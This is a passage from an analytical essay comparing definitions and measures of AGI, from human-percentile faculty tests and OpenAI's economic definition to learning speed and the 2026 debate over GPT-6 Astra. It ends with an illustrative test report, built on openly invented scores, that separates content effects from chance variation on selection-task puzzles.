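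Burnell and colleagues, also writing for Google DeepMind, propose a more detailed way to compare machines with people. They list eight basic faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The machine's result on each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

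According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly the average for mental tests, and scores followed a normal distribution, one person in 11 would be. About ten people in 11 would therefore fail this test of human-level ability. By the same calculation, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would match or beat only one person in 11 on all ten.

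"Human" can also mean all people together. Demis Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". If that covers everything some human can do, the system must play chess like Carlsen and compose like Beethoven, though no individual can do both. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject such a combined standard. A machine that solves the bar version of the selection task but fails the card version could pass if the standard is the median person, but not if it is a logician or humanity as a whole.

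None of these definitions requires a machine to fail where people fail. Such a requirement would make sense for a simulation of human psychology, or for Turing's imitation game, where perfect logic might reveal the machine. However, a machine judged by a human standard is penalised for weaknesses that people don't have but not for typical human ones. This is a poor way to measure generality, but it is reasonable for a machine that will take over people's work, because colleagues already know what people tend to get wrong.

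Burnell and colleagues take account of content effects. They cite Cheng and Holyoak's 1985 paper on permission schemas as evidence that quirks of a task can raise or lower performance, and they recommend testing each faculty with several kinds of task. This makes the average fairer but treats the content effect as noise. A system that solves every bar puzzle and no card puzzles gets the same 50% as one that solves half of each.

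### Paid work as the standard

In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". By this standard, most failures on abstract puzzles don't matter. Bars pay people to check customers' ages, but almost no one is paid to solve the equivalent puzzle with letters and numbers on cards. A content effect would matter only if it impaired paid work, for instance when an auditor has to check an unfamiliar kind of rule.

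The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. A system that beat people at highly paid desk work but could not clean a kitchen might meet the definition by share of wages but not by share of workers. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology can make a great deal of money, as the iPhone does.

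OpenAI's GDPval, a test containing tasks from 44 occupations, is close to the charter's definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without GDPval results, but adds that a high score would not have proved AGI, because completing one-off tasks is much less than holding a job for months. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists some results OpenAI did publish, including 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. These percentages alone don't show how Astra compares with human workers.

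### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead. They define this as intelligence that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

They argue that a good definition must meet three criteria:

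- **Feasible:** the goal is theoretically possible.
- **Consistent:** if the definition claims to be about generality, what it describes is really general.
- **Assessable:** there is a clear way to measure progress.

They then list well-known definitions that fail. Some fail in more than one way, but they give only one reason for each entry.

| Definition | Failed criterion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
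| Hendrycks and colleagues: match or exceed a well-educated adult | Consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Consistent | It leaves out physical tasks and tasks beyond humans |
| Chollet: learn efficiently over a range of tasks | Consistent | He calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| Morris and colleagues: do a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Feasible | Finite resources don't allow it |
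| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Feasible | No finite system could do well in all computable environments |
| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Assessable | The set of tasks to test keeps growing |

Their own definition is consistent, since they don't present it as a definition of generality. One small problem is that many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no system can learn to exceed them at it. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this.

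Ranking systems by how quickly they learn requires deciding how important each skill is. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in two hours and Welsh in 50, while another takes ten hours for each. If the two skills matter equally, the second system is better, with an average of 10 hours against 26. If bookkeeping has 90% of the weight, the first is better, with a weighted average of 6.8 hours against 10. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely irrelevant to their argument.

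The choice is relevant to their third criterion. If utility means economic value, they need much the same list of tasks as OpenAI and face the same difficulty, which is that the list keeps growing. If utility means whatever society agrees on, someone has to find out what that is. They can reasonably let each evaluator choose a definition, but then OpenAI may also choose a list of jobs. "Anything important" is therefore as vague as the phrases they criticise.

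Learning speed is also an incomplete measure, because a program that already contained the solution would need no time to learn it and would get the best possible result. Chollet's formula avoids this problem by accounting for the knowledge built into a system before training.

The remaining part of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument emphasizes learning over present ability, which changes how much the selection task matters. Failing the card version is a minor weakness in someone who can solve similar puzzles after two examples, but a serious one in someone who needs 200. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is close to what Yudkowsky means by general intelligence. They disagree with him mainly about whether to call it that.

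### Whether "general" has to be literal

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that a term can be useful even if it isn't literally accurate. They answer that semantics matter when a whole field is defining its goal. Researchers who wrongly believe that humans are general may aim only to imitate humans, and may misunderstand how to build what they want.

The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but physicists kept using it after they had split the atom. It remained useful because they agreed on which objects were atoms and could predict a great deal about them. "AGI" could remain useful in the same way if people agreed on which systems it covered. The bigger problem with the term is that people who agree on everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

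At Astra's launch in September 2026, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. ARC Prize denied that Astra's score on its games was proof of AGI.

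### The case that AGI has already arrived

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego had made a more careful case in *Nature* earlier in 2026. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they argue that general intelligence requires good performance across many domains, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a human kind of mind, because no individual person is perfect or universal.

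They then look for evidence at three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

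The selection task supports part of this reasoning. If people can have general intelligence and still fail a four-card puzzle, one foolish mistake doesn't prove that a model lacks it. But Chen's conclusion is conditional, so someone who thinks the content effect shows that humans lack general intelligence can accept that conclusion without accepting that models have general intelligence.

A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) raises the old objection that a big enough look-up table could in principle handle any task. This shows that good performance and intelligence are different things, but it doesn't make performance weak evidence of intelligence, because a table that covered more than the simplest tasks would be far too big to build. A real system that handles new questions well must be doing something other than looking up answers.

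Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make two stronger objections. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores don't establish that a model has it, because developers often train models on similar questions. They also argue that very different processes can produce the same answers. In one experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, the models tended to give confident verdicts where people tended to withhold judgment.

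The objection about training is a good reason to use new problems. Astra's results on unfamiliar games partly answer it, though those games are much simpler than the real world. The objection about processes applies to people too. Cosmides's results with switched rules suggest that people solve the bar version of the puzzle by looking for cheats, which is not a reliable way to find the logical answer. If a correct answer reached by an unreliable method is not evidence of general intelligence, then many people's correct answers to the bar version are not evidence of it either.

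Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, maintains that people and models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text. He thinks text prediction is enough to explain the models' behaviour without intelligence. He would accept a claim of AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does. That condition is too strict, because neuroscientists may one day fully explain how the brain works, and people would still be intelligent. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly argues that consistently behaving as if it were intelligent does not make a machine intelligent.

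*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The argument assumes that a machine has to model these systems to be intelligent, whereas Chen and his colleagues judge a machine by what it can do, regardless of how.

### From success on one task to success on another

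Belief in general intelligence matters in practice to anyone who has tested a system on one task and wants to use it for another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers treat results on sets of benchmarks as evidence for or against "general" intelligence, largely without reference to the research on human testing. That research provides a way to calculate what performance to expect on the new task.

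Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above the average model on a law test. A museum wants to use it to sort old letters, a task nobody has trained or tested a model on. The museum has two advisers.

- The first believes that a single ability governs performance on all tasks. She applies the typical correlation between benchmarks, 0.73, to the new task. She expects the model to be 2 × 0.73 = 1.46 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a normal distribution, it has a 98% chance of beating the average model.
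- The second believes that benchmarks correlate only because developers work on all of them. Since nobody has worked on sorting letters, he expects an average result and puts the chance at 50%.

Someone who used Kearns's lower correlation of 0.48, which controls for model size, would put it at 86%. All three would still have to test the model on some letters, because even the best model available might not be good enough for the museum. But the first adviser could reasonably run a much smaller test.

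People do not reason equally well about every subject, so inferring success on one isomorphic problem from success on another calls for more caution. With success rates of 75% on the bar version and 25% on the card version, at most a third of the people who solve the bar version could also solve the card version. Inferring success on the bar version from success on the card version is safer, as Girotto and Tentori's experiment showed. An examiner with time for only one version would therefore learn more about a successful candidate from the abstract one. The versions that models find hard may differ from those that people find hard, so a tester should give models both.

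### A test report with two scores

The following report uses invented results for three systems. Each system attempts 200 pairs of problems with the same logical structure, one in a familiar setting and one in an unfamiliar setting. All the problems are new, so no system can have memorised the answers. Both versions ask the same question. In a card problem, for example, both ask which cards could reveal a violation and state exactly what can be on the hidden sides.

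| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both versions solved | 120 | 140 | 110 |
| Pairs with only the familiar version solved | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Pairs with only the unfamiliar version solved | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Pairs with neither version solved | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average success** | **75%** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Familiar minus unfamiliar, in percentage points (95% interval)** | **30 (24 to 36)** | **0 (−4 to 4)** | **0 (−9 to 9)** |
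| Pairs with only one version solved | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Results that change when the same version is repeated | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Examples needed to reach 90% on unfamiliar versions | 15 | 200 | 80 |

All three systems have the same average score. System A depends heavily on familiar settings, since it solves 90% of the familiar versions and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Systems B and C show no such gap, but system C's failures cancel out, because it finds some problems easier in the familiar setting and just as many easier in the unfamiliar one. Counting the pairs in which a system solves only one version distinguishes C from B.

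Repeating the same version shows how often results change by chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some pairs will differ even if the setting has no effect. For system B, 10% of pairs differ, barely more than the 8% of results that change on repetition. For system C, 40% of pairs differ but only 7% of results change on repetition, so the setting must matter. If 40% of system C's results had also changed on repetition, it would probably be answering erratically.

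Which system is best depends on the standard. If the median person solves 70% of the familiar versions and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, all three systems exceed the human median on both, but none matches an expert who solves 95% of each. System B comes closest to content-independence. System A adapts fastest, reaching 90% on unfamiliar versions after 15 examples. System A suits a firm that handles only familiar cases, which can expect it to be right about 90% of the time. A firm with unfamiliar cases can expect only 60% from system A at first, so system A suits it only if the firm can supply the 15 examples.
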